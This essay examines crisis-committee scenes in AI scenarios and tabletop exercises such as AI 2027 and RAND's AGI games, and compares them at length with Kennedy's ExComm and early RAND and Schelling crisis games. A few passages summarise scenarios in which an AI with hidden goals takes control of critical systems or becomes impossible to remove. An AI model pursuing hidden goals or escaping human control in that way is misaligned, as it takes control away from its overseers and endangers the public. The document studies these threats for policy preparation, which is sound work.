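# The crisis committee as the turning point in AI scenarios and tabletop exercises

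## The crisis committee scene and the question it raises

A crisis committee is a small group that meets to make or advise on one urgent choice during an emergency. The best-known example is the ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, which advised President John F. Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Many stories and exercises about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) put such a committee at their turning point. Someone finds signs that a powerful AI system is dangerous, and a handful of executives or officials must choose whether to continue or stop.

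The scene has a fairly standard form. A small group, often ten or so people, has to answer a yes-or-no question. They face a deadline, usually because a rival is close behind. The evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot check it, and incomplete, so reasonable people in the room read it differently. They probably cannot undo their choice, because a pause may give the rival a permanent advantage, while carrying on may leave the AI in a position nobody can remove it from. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a joint committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

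Writers who set the scene this way assume that a few people in one place will make the decisions that matter. Those decisions may instead be spread among company boards, regulators, courts, investors and many competing firms, all of which make choices about AI, and the result may be something none of them chose. By 2026, both views could be tested against real decisions as well as invented ones.

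### Scenarios and tabletop exercises

A scenario is a written story, with dates, of how the future might go, which people use to think through consequences. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) credits the method to Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s, and likens Kahn's scenarios to the plot synopsis of a play or film. A plot needs a climax, and a vote by ten people in a closed room provides a much better one than three years of rulemaking.

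Some scenarios are single stories, like *AI 2027*. Others come in sets, like the five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's guide for British policymakers. The office began in 2023 with five uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far nations cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030. It discarded the implausible combinations, which left 13 of 32, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition updates the five stories and adds a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from the spread of AI use. It assigns no probabilities. A ministry is meant to test how a policy would fare in each of the five scenarios, or to pick a future it would like and work backwards to the present.

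*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios. The gloomiest, Take-Off, has no committee vote. An AI system with hidden goals comes to control critical systems because people under pressure from an arms race dismiss the warnings, each of which looks like an isolated fault. One of the two main variables across the set is whether a single dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two possible endings, and the event that decides between them need not be a vote. In the scenario about stalled progress, the ending depends on whether the leading company's largest training run produces a reliable system. A committee scene is therefore one option among several for scenario writers, and some do without one.

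A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people play assigned roles and discuss or choose responses to an unfolding situation. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes tabletops from games. Players at a tabletop talk through a simulated emergency, mostly to find weak points in their plans. The emergency stays fixed in the simplest version, but in a more advanced one the facilitator sends messages that change it. A game often involves two or more opposing teams and explores the consequences of their moves. People use both words for AI exercises, and RAND has used both for the same sessions.

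Practitioners differ on whether a tabletop exercise should put participants under time pressure. FEMA's *Types of Training and Exercises* describes an informal, stress-free discussion without time pressure, while Borchers et al. (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, describe small groups working through time-constrained scenarios. RAND's AI exercises are also time-constrained. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the format as ten to 16 participants, two hours and two turns. Any exercise in this format will have a small group responding in a hurry, whatever the subject, so the small group and short deadline are very weak evidence that a real AI crisis would have either.

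Governments, research institutes and companies all commission these scenarios and exercises. The British scenarios came from the government's science office, AI Security Institute and technology department. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the full-day exercise in spring 2025 behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, with players from government, industry, universities and foreign partners. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

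Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI told her that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026), a critic of doom stories in cybersecurity policy, suspects that such exercises double as marketing aimed at members of Congress. He grants that contingency planning is worthwhile but questions the companies' motive. A company with a motive to tell a frightening story may still be telling a true one, but the motive is a good reason to ask who paid for a scenario before treating its plot as a finding.

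### Frontier firms, takeoff and lead

A frontier firm is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. There are few of them, and the Government Office for Science expects the market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030. This concentration is the best initial argument for the one-room picture, because if only three or four companies matter, their chief executives matter a great deal.

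Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. *AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff. An AI that can do the job of the best human coder appears in March 2027, and by December an AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The same team's later story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes a slow takeoff. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it in a 2026 video, the United States and China agree to hold AI back, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

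The value of a lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival, depends on the speed of takeoff. In *AI 2027*, the leading company is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computer chips) every week by September 2027. At that rate, a two-month pause means forgoing more than eight years of progress at the old pace. That is why the committee faces a deadline. If takeoff were slower, or the lead were several years, the committee could commission more tests and meet again months later.

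A very short lead makes the committee's vote more urgent but also less decisive. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from the group behind *AI 2027*, starts from the observation that several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the beginning of 2026. It gives the leading firm two strong competitors, each one month behind. If that firm's committee votes to stop, both competitors pass it within weeks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which teams play states and AI companies. Several teams often reached the most powerful kind of AI simultaneously.

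### Who decides, and for whom

Some committees in AI scenarios and exercises make decisions, while others only give advice. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes and the company slows down. In the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, the players sit as a Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council, and make a recommendation to a president who is not in the room. The president is free to reject the recommendation, even if it is unanimous.

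A concentrated decision is a choice by a few people that largely determines what everyone else does. For example, when a head teacher closes a school because of snow, several hundred children have no lessons that day. A dispersed decision is an outcome that results from the separate choices of many people or organizations, none of which settles it alone. The amount of traffic that morning is one example, because it depends on thousands of drivers each deciding whether to drive.

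Both distinctions concern a decision's reach, which is the set of people, firms and states whose conduct it can change. The head teacher can close the school but cannot keep the children off the ice. A government committee may have full authority over one American laboratory but none over a laboratory in China or a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded. Reach can also exceed formal power, as when everybody follows the view of an adviser who has no authority.

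Five questions make it possible to compare an invented vote with a real one:

1. Who was in the room? The number matters less than who was absent. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, a later report in the same RAND series, covers 26 games with players from business and civil society as well as government. In nearly all of them players worried that AI would displace whole categories of workers. The games were about economic disruption to begin with, so the wider guest list cannot take all the credit.
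2. Who set the deadline? It might be a rival's progress, an official's ultimatum or a facilitator with a stopwatch. If someone at the table could have moved the date, the urgency was partly a choice.
3. Did the group decide or advise?
4. How far did its decision reach? The test is what other people did differently afterwards, and a press release is poor evidence of that.
5. What was settled elsewhere? Courts, investors, staff and foreign governments may have closed off most of the options before the meeting began, or reopened them the week after.

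None of the five requires assuming beforehand that one picture is right. A case can also be mixed, with a small group making a real decision within limits that others had set.

### What to prepare for

The answer affects what people do now. If a forecaster expects the decisive moment to come in one room, the sensible preparation is to find out who will be in it and get them ready. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends much of this for the US government: briefings, regular drills, a hotline with trained staff, and a unit whose job includes alerting national security advisers in an emergency. Explaining the reasoning behind RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that Washington is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policy made in advance, and more likely to improvise through a series of crises.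 If they are right, rehearsing for those crises is about the best preparation available.

The companies seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Curi, their planning consists mainly of racing to educate members of Congress. Executives think regulation cannot pass at present, and they want to shape whatever measures lawmakers turn to after the first disaster. Congress, with 535 voting members, is much larger than a crisis committee, but a company's lobbyists can still approach its members one by one.

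If the decisions will instead be spread across dozens of firms and several governments, briefing the president's advisers does very little about a company that has no one at the meeting and no duty to obey it. Preparation then means law that binds every developer, technical standards, and agreements between firms or between states, all of which take years and have to exist before the emergency. The *AI 2027* team has moved in this direction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the team called for a deal between all the major world powers and a verified slowdown, with many companies in many countries building up gradually, which no single committee could deliver. This is not exactly a change of mind, since *AI 2027* itself stated that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation.

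Preparing for many decision-makers can also fail. In the most cooperative of the British government's five scenarios, allied countries agree on safety standards, but compliance is partial and inspectors struggle to confirm who is following them.

Some measures are useful either way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that AI scenarios go underused because nobody translates them into the capabilities a government needs, and it proposes looking for "no-regret" measures, which help without backfiring. Government auditors inside AI companies, which Wasil and colleagues also recommend, are a plausible candidate. They would give a crisis committee better evidence and give a regulator something to enforce. But officials' time and legislators' patience are limited, so at the margin someone has to choose between running more drills and adding more provisions to a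 bill.

### Resemblance and descent

The committee scene in AI scenarios closely resembles Kennedy's ExComm, but the resemblance doesn't prove that one derives from the other. RAND's designers say they drew on RAND's own "Day After" method. Lawson traces the method's name to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and the wargaming behind the method to RAND in the 1950s. The resemblance also has more ordinary explanations. A tabletop exercise needs a small group, a story needs a climax, and American presidents do take advice from committees in emergencies, so any realistic exercise about an American emergency is likely to contain one. Showing that the scene derives from the ExComm would take firmer evidence, such as a designer who names the ExComm as a model or an exercise that copies its procedure.

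## Kennedy's ExComm, October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane had taken them two days earlier. Kennedy called in a group of advisers, and for six days they met in secret while he kept most of his public engagements. On the evening of 22 October he announced on television that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba.

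The advisers had no official name for most of that week. Kennedy created the ExComm only on the 22nd, in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, and it first met under that name the next morning. He had settled on a blockade, the choice that made the group famous, three days before that meeting.

The memorandum made Kennedy chairman and named twelve other regular members: the vice president, the attorney general, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two deputy secretaries, an ambassador-at-large and two White House aides. Meetings were often larger. Twenty-two people attended on 20 October, when Kennedy made up his mind.

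### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy at first favoured bombing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, he was certain on the first day that the United States should at a minimum destroy the missiles it knew about. Two days later he met nine advisers in the White House living quarters and afterwards recorded his recollection of the discussion. In the excerpts published in the National Archives' *Leaders in Crisis*, he says that opinion had switched during the day from a first strike to a blockade.

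The consensus lasted one night. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) reconstructs the argument at the State Department on 19 October. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had slept badly and now wanted an air strike. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed with him, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was not in the American tradition. Secretary of State Dean Rusk then divided the advisers into working groups to develop each plan. By late afternoon some of them had begun to favor a tougher blockade, which would come with a demand to remove the missiles and leave open a later air strike.

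The president missed all this because he was campaigning in the Midwest. He feigned a cold on the 20th, flew back, and found his advisers split into four camps. Bundy and Taylor wanted to start with an air strike. Robert Kennedy, Dillon, McCone and the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson wanted a blockade as an ultimatum. Rusk wanted a blockade to freeze the build-up while they decided what to do next. McNamara and Adlai Stevenson, the UN ambassador, wanted a blockade to open negotiations.

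The minutes of the National Security Council (1962) give the military case against bombing. The chiefs' plan involved 800 sorties, which McNamara expected to kill several thousand Russians and destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. Taylor replied that this was the last chance to destroy them, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. After more than two hours, Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and to prepare a strike for Monday or Tuesday. The next day he adopted Rusk's word for the blockade, "quarantine". According to the State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Rusk wanted to avoid comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

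The minutes record no vote, although Taylor told the other chiefs that evening that Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson had cast "the decisive votes". Taylor's own report of the meeting, in the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*, suggests that Kennedy made the decision himself and overruled the chiefs. Kennedy had told Taylor that he knew the chiefs were unhappy with the decision and trusted them to support it. The president also made the decision at a later meeting. According to the official record, the State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), McNamara recommended calling up 24 air reserve squadrons and the president approved.

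The ExComm advised Kennedy, who made the decision himself, whereas the members of the committee in *AI 2027* vote. The ExComm's advice still mattered a good deal. Within four days of listening to it, Kennedy had moved from supporting bombing to supporting a blockade. He received a drafted paper for each of those options, but none for leaving the missiles where they were.

### What set the deadline

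The pace of Soviet construction set the first deadline. On 16 October, intelligence officers thought the missiles could be operational within two weeks, according to Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. By the 20th, sixteen medium-range missiles were operational and could fire about eighteen hours after an order. Kennedy expected about fifty by mid-December. The threat therefore grew gradually, and some missiles were ready before Kennedy chose a response.

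The other deadlines came from within Washington. Reporters were close to the story, and Bundy warned on the 20th that pressure from the press was becoming intense. The armed services also had a timetable, but it sometimes meant waiting. On the morning of the 20th, Taylor thought Kennedy might want to attack the next day, and the chiefs agreed to advise strongly against it because they wanted until the 23rd to prepare a larger strike.

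Kennedy's advisers could argue for days mainly because, as far as they knew, the Soviet government had not realised that they had found the missiles. If Kennedy had been forced to decide within a day on 16 October, he would probably have ordered the air strike he then favoured. A committee in a fast AI takeoff, with a rival a month behind, would have much less time to change its mind.

### The smaller meeting on 27 October

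The ExComm's worst day was Saturday, 27 October. The evening before, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. As the Saturday morning meeting began, news arrived that he had publicly added a second condition, that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey, fifteen Jupiters that the administration considered obsolete. Kennedy was inclined to accept, but most of his advisers opposed the trade because it would look like abandoning an ally under threat.

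That evening President Kennedy met with some of the group in his office. They agreed on a formal letter accepting Friday's terms and, at Rusk's suggestion, a message that Robert Kennedy would deliver only in person and aloud. The message was that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey once the crisis was over, provided Moscow never described the withdrawal as part of a deal. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at 7.45 p.m. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive reproduces in translation, Robert Kennedy said the withdrawal would take four to five months and asked for an answer by the next day.

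The participants disagreed about how many people took part. Rusk named five people, Sorensen said six and Bundy listed nine. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington knew besides himself and his brother. The list of nine in Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023) matches Bundy's. Comparing that list with the membership in Kennedy's memorandum shows which regular members he left out.

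| Regular member | Office | Position on 20 October | Knew of the Turkey assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | President, chairman | Chose the blockade | Yes |
| Lyndon Johnson | Vice president | Absent | No |
| Dean Rusk | Secretary of state | Blockade to freeze the build-up | Yes |
| Robert McNamara | Secretary of defense | Blockade, then negotiation | Yes |
| Douglas Dillon | Secretary of the treasury | Blockade as ultimatum | No |
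| Robert Kennedy | Attorney general | Blockade as ultimatum | Yes |
| John McCone | Director of the CIA | Blockade as ultimatum | No |
| George Ball | Under secretary of state | Blockade | Yes |
| Roswell Gilpatric | Deputy secretary of defense | Blockade, perhaps a strike later | Yes |
| Maxwell Taylor | Chairman, Joint Chiefs | Air strike | No |
| Llewellyn Thompson | Ambassador-at-large | Blockade as ultimatum | Yes |
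| Theodore Sorensen | Special counsel | Blockade, apparently to negotiate | Yes |
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | Air strike | Yes |

The ExComm met again at nine o'clock, after Robert Kennedy had been to see Dobrynin. The president read out a message from General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, about the difficulty any trade over Turkey would cause the alliance.

The secret held for a quarter of a century after Kennedy's death. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how he misled three former presidents about it by telephone, and how Robert Kennedy returned a letter from Khrushchev that put the understanding in writing. The US Air Force removed the missiles without its leaders knowing why, and McNamara told John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the removal, not to ask about the reason.

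Nine people could promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but they couldn't do it alone. The Turkish armed forces had the final word on the Turkish side. The National Security Archive (2023) recounts that Washington had to reverse planned cuts in military aid and send a missile submarine to the port of Izmir before the last Jupiter came down on 24 April 1963. Although very few people made the decision, carrying it out took six months of bargaining with others who did not know the reason for the talks.

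### Outside the room

Several of the most dangerous events of 27 October happened without any decision by the ExComm.

A Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. By most accounts, two Soviet generals on the island, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order after they failed to reach their commander. Their instructions allowed them to fire if the Americans attacked, but a single reconnaissance plane was hardly an attack, so they stretched their authority. Khrushchev learned of the order afterwards. The ExComm had agreed days earlier that the United States would respond to such a loss by bombing an anti-aircraft site. Kennedy held off and talked of bombing one if another plane was shot down.

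On the same day Captain Charles Maultsby, flying another U-2 from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect air samples, lost his bearings and strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to protect him carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles because of the raised alert level. The air force had scheduled the flight as a routine one under its standing authority, and no one at the White House had thought to cancel it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that such a plane could easily be mistaken for a bomber.

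In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to signal it to surface. McNamara had described the procedure to the ExComm on the 24th, and Washington had notified Moscow, but the submarine's crew had apparently not heard of it. The destroyers' crews did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the torpedo made ready. He said that Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, helped calm Savitsky down. Other submariners doubted the story, and historians still argue over how close Savitsky came to firing. He seems to have needed Moscow's permission, but he could not contact Moscow from under water. Discipline and a colleague held him back, since the weapon had no mechanical lock.

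Khrushchev and the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, made the remaining choices. They broadcast Saturday's letter about Turkey by radio because, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *As Seen by the US*, Khrushchev feared an invasion and did not want to wait for translation and telegraphing. The broadcast turned a private proposal into a public demand, which Kennedy could then accept only in secret. On Sunday the 28th, without consulting Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, they agreed to withdraw the missiles and again announced their decision by radio.

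Kennedy could not remove those missiles on his own without going to war, and his advisers badly underestimated what a war would involve. The CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President, Attorney General, Secretary McNamara, General Taylor* records complete agreement on 21 October that military action must include invading and occupying Cuba. The Soviet forces there had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. McNamara learned this at a conference in Havana in 1992 and had to hold on to a table, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*.

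The Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* finds that recent overviews tend to treat the outcome as both lucky and nearly catastrophic. That view may slightly underrate the leaders' role. Kennedy alone decided not to retaliate for Anderson's death, and his decision prevented two generals' mistake from becoming a war.

### The memoir, the dramas and the tapes

For two decades most people knew the ExComm through Robert Kennedy's account. *Thirteen Days* (Kennedy, 1969) describes a long and honest argument among equals. Sorensen edited the book, which appeared the year after its author's assassination. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen admitted that Kennedy's diary had explicitly described the missiles in Turkey as part of the deal and that he had cut this from the book.

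President Kennedy had meanwhile left a better source. He had secretly recorded the meetings in the Cabinet Room, and between 1983 and 1997 his presidential library released 22 hours of tape. Sheldon Stern, the library's historian, was the first person outside the ExComm to hear them. In the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* he sets the memoir's claims against the recordings:

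- Robert Kennedy wrote that the members had no rank and no chairman, and that Rusk often could not attend. Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings.
- He wrote that the morality of a surprise attack took up more time in the first five days than any other matter. The subject came up, but it did not dominate.
- He wrote that some members seemed to lose their judgment and stability under pressure. Stern hears nothing of the kind on the tapes.
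- He presented himself as a supporter of the blockade. On the first day, according to Stern, he argued for a full invasion.

Stern overcorrects in places. He writes that McNamara continued to call for a full invasion after 18 October and that Robert Kennedy kept pressing for one. But in the minutes of the meeting on the 20th, the most important of the crisis, McNamara argues for a blockade followed by negotiation. Robert Kennedy does say this is the last chance to destroy Castro, but he then says they should begin with a blockade and bomb only if the Soviets keep building. The minutes are a note-taker's summary, and there is no tape to check them against because the meeting took place in the living quarters, where President Kennedy had no recording system.

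Stern also rejects the Trollope ploy, the story that the crisis ended because Robert Kennedy had the clever idea of answering Friday's letter and ignoring Saturday's. He calls it a myth invented to hide the trade. The formal letter did answer Friday's terms, so the story accurately describes the public half of the settlement, but it leaves out the half that Robert Kennedy delivered in person.

The dramas repeated much of this. *The Missiles of October*, a 1974 television play, drew on the memoir and so left out the deal that the memoir had concealed. The film *Thirteen Days* (2000) took the memoir's title but worked from Ernest May and Philip Zelikow's transcripts. The film's largest role is Kenneth O'Donnell, a presidential aide who was not a regular member of the ExComm. Neither drama could use Orlov's account of B-59, which became public only in 2002.

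May and Zelikow published their transcripts in 1997 as *The Kennedy Tapes*. Stern (2000), reviewing the book for *The Atlantic Monthly*, found errors in every meeting he checked. Kennedy called nuclear war "the final failure", but the transcript had "the prime failure". When General Curtis LeMay of the air force told the president that he was in a pretty bad fix, Kennedy answered, "You're in with me." The book had only an unclear joking reply. The most serious mistake was the omission of Rusk's two assurances to Kennedy on 18 October that two-thirds of the American republics in a defence treaty would support action against Cuba. Readers would think that Kennedy chose a blockade partly because he lacked allies, when his chief diplomat had told him to expect their support. The editors corrected three of the errors in a later printing without saying so, and Zelikow and others produced a revised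 edition in 2001.

### Allison's three models

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the crisis to show that an explanation of a government's action depends on what one assumes a government is. In a 1969 article and the book *Essence of Decision* (1971), he set out three models, each of which can account for the blockade.

Graham Allison's rational actor model treats the government as a single person who compares the options and picks the best. Doing nothing would leave some fifty missiles in Cuba by December. An air strike would kill Russians and probably miss some launchers. A blockade would use force without a surprise attack and leave the next move to Khrushchev, with an air strike still available if he chose badly. McNamara's list of advantages and disadvantages on 20 October is almost a textbook example of this reasoning. The model does not explain well why the group's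 ranking of the same options changed on the 18th and again on the 19th, when the facts had changed much less.

In the organizational model, governments act through large bodies that do what they have rehearsed. The air strike Kennedy could weigh against the blockade was the one the services knew how to carry out. He wanted to hit only the missiles, but Taylor kept adding bombers and fighter aircraft to the targets. The timing of the choice also depended on routine. Ray Cline of the CIA told the 20 October meeting that no U-2 had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly to avoid setting off the new air defences. With an earlier flight, Kennedy might have faced fewer working missiles and had longer to decide.

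The governmental politics model explains the blockade as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and allies. Its best evidence is that between 19 and 20 October, two supporters of an air strike, Dillon and McCone, came to accept a blockade as a first step that left a strike possible later. Bundy and Taylor still favored an air strike. Three of the four camps could agree to start with a blockade as long as they didn't have to agree on what came next, and Kennedy's decision left that question open.

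The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison let presidents off too lightly. Krasner argued that a president is responsible for the result because he appoints the bargainers and decides which of them to listen to. The record of October 1962 mostly supports him. The Joint Chiefs had a large organization, a rehearsed plan and a unanimous opinion, and Kennedy turned them down. But Kennedy's authority worked mainly on the people he dealt with directly. Of Allison's three models, only the organizational one does much to explain Maultsby's flight.

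### Janis and the well-run committee

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of close-knit groups can want agreement so badly that they stop testing their plans. His leading example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles that Kennedy approved in 1961. His counterexample was the ExComm, which included many of the same people but followed a much better procedure. Members questioned matters outside their own departments, worked in subgroups, heard outside experts, and met without the president so that they would not defer to him.

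Rusk's working groups did produce competing plans, and they changed people's minds. But Kennedy's absence was less of a safeguard than Janis supposed. Before leaving on the 19th, he had asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open and his brother Robert to pull the group together. Both men began their arguments that day by saying they had just spoken to the president.

Janis also had to rely on memoirs, because the tapes were still secret. The sociologist David Gibson, who studied the recordings turn by turn in *Talk at the Brink* (2012), found that the group settled on a blockade partly by not discussing its worst danger, which was that if it failed, Kennedy might have to bomb missiles that had become operational while he waited. This resembles the avoidance that Janis thought the ExComm had escaped.

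The hardest case for Janis is 27 October, when the advisers were nearly unanimous against trading the Turkish missiles. The crisis ended because Kennedy did not follow their advice. They spent the whole day contradicting him to his face, and that candour seems to rule out groupthink, but Janis's argument also requires their judgment to have been good.

Stevenson was also attacked for his candour. On 20 October he had urged a trade over Turkey, a week before Kennedy secretly agreed to one. That December *The Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official who accused Stevenson of wanting "a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that appeased Hitler. According to the historian Gregg Herken, whom the National Security Archive cites, the official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into a draft of the article.

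## Crisis games before AI, 1950s to 1990s

RAND staff were already playing crisis games in February 1955, more than seven years before the ExComm first met. The people who worked out the basic format (teams, secret moves, and a group that plays the rest of the world) cannot have copied it from Kennedy's advisers. Later designers might have, and some officials might have brought habits from the games to the ExComm's meetings.

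### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s two RAND divisions built rival games, both called the Cold War Game. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructs them from the archives. In the mathematicians' game, players ran 19 countries with simple economies under fixed rules. In one entry in the table of hydrogen bomb effects, the target lost half its capital and 30 per cent of its people. In one session, the United States and the Soviet Union began by bombing each other, and the player in charge of the Middle East then occupied both.

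RAND's social scientists objected that politics does not follow fixed rules. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues designed their own version and ran it four times by April 1956. The last round took a month and nearly all the working time of 13 team members, including three senior diplomats. American, Soviet and Western European teams could do anything their governments could plausibly do. They sent their moves secretly to referees, who ruled on the consequences and could leak a move to the other teams, sometimes in garbled form. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would, but the American team could try any strategy it thought best.

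A separate Committee on Nature supplied events outside any government's control, such as famines, riots, inventions and the deaths of leaders. Goldhamer considered the committee vital because "without it reality would be reduced to government initiated action".

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. Emery argues that realism made the players feel the weight of their choices. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that people who called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the moves. But the two games also differed in their rules, secrecy and teams, so nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from realism. The comparison is better evidence that a game's design affects its outcome, since two groups in the same organization gamed the same conflict within about two years and only one game led to nuclear war.

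In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) recommended the technique for teaching, trying out strategies and finding questions that needed research. By then Davison had taken it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield ran a game about the collapse of the Polish government. In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) admitted that people still found it odd for grown men to play such games.

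### Schelling's Berlin games

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, disliked how RAND gamed limited war. The designers fixed the limits beforehand, but he thought the two sides in Korea had discovered them by fighting, and he wanted players to find the limits themselves. He told a Harvard seminar in 1988 that he had tried a new format at MIT in 1960 (transcript in Gould 2003, *Living in the Question*). The idea of using it for Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening the Western position, came out of a dinner in Washington in July 1961 that the White House aide Walt Rostow attended. Schelling and another economist, Alan Ferguson, spent the summer at RAND preparing the game.

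Nitze (1961), in *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, a secret memorandum from the Pentagon official who sponsored the game, gave it the cover name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning" and set out the procedure:

1. The players read a scenario that ends with some military step imminent or under way.
2. A Blue team for the United States and a Red team for the Soviet Union, each of four people at most, write their strategies at the same time. A strategy covers the team's immediate moves, the replies it expects and what it will do about each.
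3. A control team of two or three, with several consultants, combines the strategies and works out where they would lead. It adds accidents and the actions of other countries, then gives each side its own, different intelligence.
4. The teams repeat this until they have held four sessions in two days.
5. Everyone reads the other side's papers, and the teams assess the likely outcome separately before a general discussion.

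The Hoover Institution's archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) dates the game to 8–11 September and lists another at Camp David three weeks later.

| | Mathematicians' game, about 1954 | Social scientists' game, April 1956 | Berlin game, September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides | Players jointly running 19 countries | American, Soviet and Western European teams | American and Soviet teams |
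| Who ruled on consequences | Designers, through fixed rules and tables | Referees and the Committee on Nature | Control team |
| What players saw | One another's boards | What the referees passed on | What the control team passed on |
| Length | Two weeks | About a month | A long weekend |
| Nuclear war | Yes | No | No |

The control team's main difficulty was keeping the crisis going. Schelling and Ferguson had hoped to study how the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, would behave as war approached, but the players never let the crisis get that far. Schelling said that without invented accidents and misunderstandings, he would have had to send everyone home at noon on Saturday.

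Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, suggested at the seminar that timing might partly explain the calm. A team's toughest measures often took longest to carry out, so its opponents mostly saw the mild ones. He also complained that both teams were really playing Americans. Schelling replied that officials playing the Soviets showed what they privately expected of Moscow, rather than what they said in speeches. That is a good defence of the game as a way to study American officials, but it helps little in predicting what Khrushchev would have done.

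### Who had played before October 1962

Nitze's list of proposed players includes only one of the ExComm's thirteen regular members, McGeorge Bundy, and doesn't show whether he actually played. The CIA names are blacked out, but they probably don't include John McCone, who did not join the agency until that November. John McNaughton, who later had to get the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, was an alternate.

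Schelling remembered Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, at the first Berlin game, and said that players in both Berlin games were mostly at the level of deputy assistant secretary, well below the cabinet. He also mentioned Nitze, who attended ExComm meetings without being a regular member, and Admiral George Anderson, who headed the navy during the blockade, as the kind of people who played the Soviet side. He didn't say when they played. Robert Kennedy and Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, played in a game about insurgency on October 31, 1963, a year too late to prepare them for the Cuban missile crisis.

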